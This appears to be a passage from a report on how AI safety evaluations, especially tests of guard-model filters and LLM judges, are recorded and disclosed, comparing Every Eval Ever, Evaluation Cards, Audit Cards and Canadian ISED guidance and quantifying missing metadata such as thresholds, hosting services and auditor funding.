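Batzner and colleagues show the value of such files by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks and comparing each item with HELM's official results. On one benchmark, the official record contained blank answers from a model called Pythia, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs used different examples despite having the same settings. Someone comparing only the overall scores could have mistaken either problem for a difference in ability.

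When an item has no numerical score, the converter for lm-eval-harness, another testing program, enters zero and marks the answer as incorrect. In a filter test, a verdict that the software could not read might then look the same as a wrong verdict, and an auditor would need the original log to tell them apart.

Another problem for safety filters is that each record describes a single model, while a guarded product contains at least a filter and a main model, and some filters are themselves two models. EvalEval's reviewers plan to add support for systems with several models. Until then, testers would have to describe the other models, the threshold and the safety policy in free-form notes, and would probably do so inconsistently.

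Reviewers also point out that the format does not distinguish a score for one language from an average over several. This could hide a failure like Llama Guard 3's in Igbo, because readers might mistake the average for a score in the language they care about.

### How much information is missing

Testers rarely report which service hosted the model, even though the same model can give different answers on different services. In the Every Eval Ever collection, 80.6% of runs had no entry for the hosting service, and another 18.4% had the entry "unknown".

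That figure depends heavily on the large number of results from alphaXiv, but even without them, less than 4% of runs would name a hosting service. Only 2,383 runs in the whole collection name one, and the 4% limit holds even if none of those came from alphaXiv. Some runs are right not to name a service, because testers who run a model on their own machines are supposed to name the local software instead.

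In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured missing information more broadly. Their system combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then warns readers about gaps. They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the system checked whether the record included the temperature and maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, it also checked for details such as the test's plan and limits. At least one of these settings was missing from 48,698 of 50,461 combinations (96.5%).

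Some of the 96.5% of results with missing settings may still be reproducible, because the settings may appear in the text of a paper, where the software that collected the results did not find them. A record that passes this check may also be inadequate for a filter, because it can omit the filter's threshold and policy. These can change a guard model's result completely, whereas temperature makes no difference if the model's score is the probability of the word "unsafe".

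Developers' own results had the largest gaps. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%, so an auditor who has only the developer's result is less likely to find the settings in its record. The difference may arise because outsiders more often use standard testing software, whose logs a converter can read.

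For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the collection, only one party had reported a result. Developer-only reporting was much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for tests of AI agents (15.1%), so most of the safety results probably come from a single independent source.

When different organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the system uses the same 5% limit however small the test was. For example, if two testers each drew their own sample of 200 harmful prompts for a filter with a true recall of 88%, their results would differ by more than five percentage points about 12% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain disagreement in half the cases, but the 51.9% figure doesn't measure the share of results that are wrong.

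Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, equivalent to three of their 28 entries. This probably reflects the coverage of their sources as much as the practices of benchmark developers, because the system found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks and had little to draw on for the rest. The entries that nobody had completed included a link to a plan registered before the test, which would help an auditor find out whether a developer had published only its best result.

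### Two comparisons of guard models

GuardBench and the Artificial Analysis comparison illustrate how results for filters would fit these formats.

| Information | GuardBench leaderboard | Artificial Analysis comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the published result | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Who produced it | Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built the benchmark | Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA |
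| Relationship to the filters' developers | Third party, if the benchmark's makers ran the tests | Third party for most filters, but debatable for NVIDIA's |
| Source of the labels | 40 existing datasets | Three public datasets |
| Scores | One F1 score for each of six pools | F1, recall, specificity and delay |

Neither date in the table is necessarily the date of a test run. A leaderboard can also combine results from different times, so an auditor would need a run date for each filter.

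The relationship between Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA is harder to classify. Reuel and colleagues describe a "collaborative" category between first and third party, which seems to suit NVIDIA's own guard models. But Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, so a contributor could reasonably choose "third party" for those too. Either label would be less useful to an auditor than a sentence explaining who paid for the work, who chose the models and who could see the results before publication.

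The labels are also difficult to summarise. For GuardBench, an auditor would have to find out how the makers of 40 datasets labelled their texts. The scores are easier to summarise, but an auditor could check a claim about false alarms only against the Artificial Analysis figures, because GuardBench's leaderboard reports only F1.

### What the formats ask about the evaluator

Every Eval Ever records facts about a test run, while Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the people and organisations behind it. They propose that every audit report state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that the report explain the auditors' choices, assumptions and limitations.

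One of their proposals is that auditors state in advance which changes would make a result obsolete, such as substantial retraining or a new use for the system. An auditor of a filter could say that the result no longer applies once the operator changes the threshold, the policy or the main model. This is more useful than an expiry date, because a filter might stay the same for a year or change the next day.

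Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, by how much information they contained. On each subject, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

| Subject | Average score | Reports with no information |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | 1.25 | 0 of 20 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 0 of 20 |
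| Who the auditors were | 0.75 | 8 of 20 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 | 13 of 20 |
| How somebody chose and paid them | 0.15 | 17 of 20 |

The scores measure openness, not the quality of the tests. A report could receive full marks for its account of review by saying that it had no outside review and explaining why. The reports that gave no information about selection and payment included all those from the UK's government institute and from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Readers can guess how a government institute is funded, but not whether a developer limited what it could publish. The newest report in this sample dates from February 2025, so later reports may be better.

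Staufer and colleagues leave the technical details of scoring to guidance on each type of evaluation, so a complete audit card could describe the auditors' qualifications and funding without naming the judge model that produced the score. Every Eval Ever can record the judge's exact instructions but has no dedicated field for who paid for the test.

The table compares what each approach asks about the organisation, the evaluator model and the age of the result. It includes guidance from the Canadian government, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

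| Source | Evaluating organisation | Evaluator model | Age of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Relationship to the model's developer | Name and instructions, if the log contains them | Run time optional, record time required |
| Evaluation Cards | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Judge's settings, shown to technical readers | Not part of the basic reproducibility check |
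| Audit Cards | Expertise, background, selection and payment | Left to guidance on the type of evaluation | Conditions that make the result obsolete |
| ISED | Relationship to the developer or the company deploying the system | Version, instructions and extent of human checking | Version of the tested model and date of the dataset |

None of them specifically asks whether the evaluator model is related to the filter, or how far their errors overlap.

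### Official guidance and the law

ISED, Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development, asks evaluators to publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflicts of interest. Its guidance is part of a series in which government bodies from several countries, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, share advice on testing AI.

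ISED's guidance is unusually specific about LLM judges. ISED asks testers who use one to report the judge's version and instructions, and how far people checked its verdicts. It also warns that a judge may make systematic mistakes when counting refusals, and recommends that people check some of its verdicts.

This advice would correct many of the omissions in current reports, but testers who follow it could still leave the judge's recall unknown, because a small random check may include very few harmful answers. The guidance does not recommend reporting recall and the false positive rate separately, or including a minimum number of harmful items in the check.

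The guidance also omits several facts that matter for filters. It calls for the date the tester created the dataset, but not the date of the test. It lists safeguards as something a tester may assess, but doesn't explain how to test them or specifically call for a filter's threshold. A careful tester would still report the threshold, because the guidance calls for any settings that could affect the result. It has no rule for unreadable verdicts.

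ISED presents all this as advice, not a legal duty. It refers readers to similar advice in NIST 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither reference makes the advice binding on companies that sell filters.

Legal requirements for audits tend to be less detailed than this guidance. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including voluntary standards, AI companies' own safety policies and laws such as the EU's AI Act. They concluded that most gave little guidance on how to report an audit rigorously. A framework can therefore call for an audit without requiring the report to name the judge or give the test date. The 2025 review does not cover rules adopted since.

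A general requirement may still imply some of these details. According to Batzner and colleagues, the EU's AI Act mandates reproducible risk assessments. Nobody could reproduce a filter's score without knowing its version, threshold and policy, so a regulator could argue that this requirement covers all three. But a company could argue that a broad description of its method is enough. An explicit list would settle the matter more easily than a dispute after an audit.

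### Whether the reporting is worth the effort

Some information is very easy to record during a test. Testing software already has the start time of the run, the name of the judge it called and the instructions it sent. Saving the threshold and the filter version would take a few more lines of code. Recovering these facts from a paper a year later is much harder, and sometimes impossible. It is therefore best to require them from the tester when the test runs, rather than from someone who later copies the score into a database.

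Forms that people have to complete by hand are less promising. Reuel and colleagues note that such forms duplicate work developers already do for other documents, and that evaluators have not widely adopted them. These are good reasons to use automatic records, but weaker reasons not to ask about payment and conflicts of interest, because no software log contains the answers and a short statement would usually be enough.

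Supporters also argue that shared records let people avoid repeating tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in their collection would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices, including LLM judges. That is only 96 cents per result, so the saving on an ordinary automated test is small. The estimate assumes short prompts and answers and excludes human labels, repeated runs and tests of AI agents, all of which can cost far more.

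Stored results are most useful to an auditor when a company has retired the judge or replaced the filter, because nobody can repeat the test after that.

Keeping the texts also creates risks. A file of harmful prompts that a filter missed shows readers how to get past it. ISED advises evaluators to share dangerous material and successful jailbreaks only with suitable recipients, such as the developer or a government institute. It also recommends keeping part of a test set private so that developers cannot train on it. Real users' conversations would also need protection to preserve their privacy.

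A tester can keep the prompts and verdicts secret and still allow an audit. The tester can publish the date, the versions, the threshold and the counts of each kind of error, along with a hash of the file of prompts and verdicts. An auditor with permission to read the file can then confirm that it matches the hash and examine the labels. The public could not check the labels, but they would know that the tester had not changed the file after publishing the score.

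How much a tester should do beyond this depends on what the filter protects against. ISED recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risks and likely impact. A small company that filters insults from a game's chat could reasonably publish an automatic record and a short statement of who ran the test. The cost of several hundred human labels and an outside auditor is easier to justify for a filter meant to block help with weapons or self-harm, because an unnoticed error could lead to deaths.
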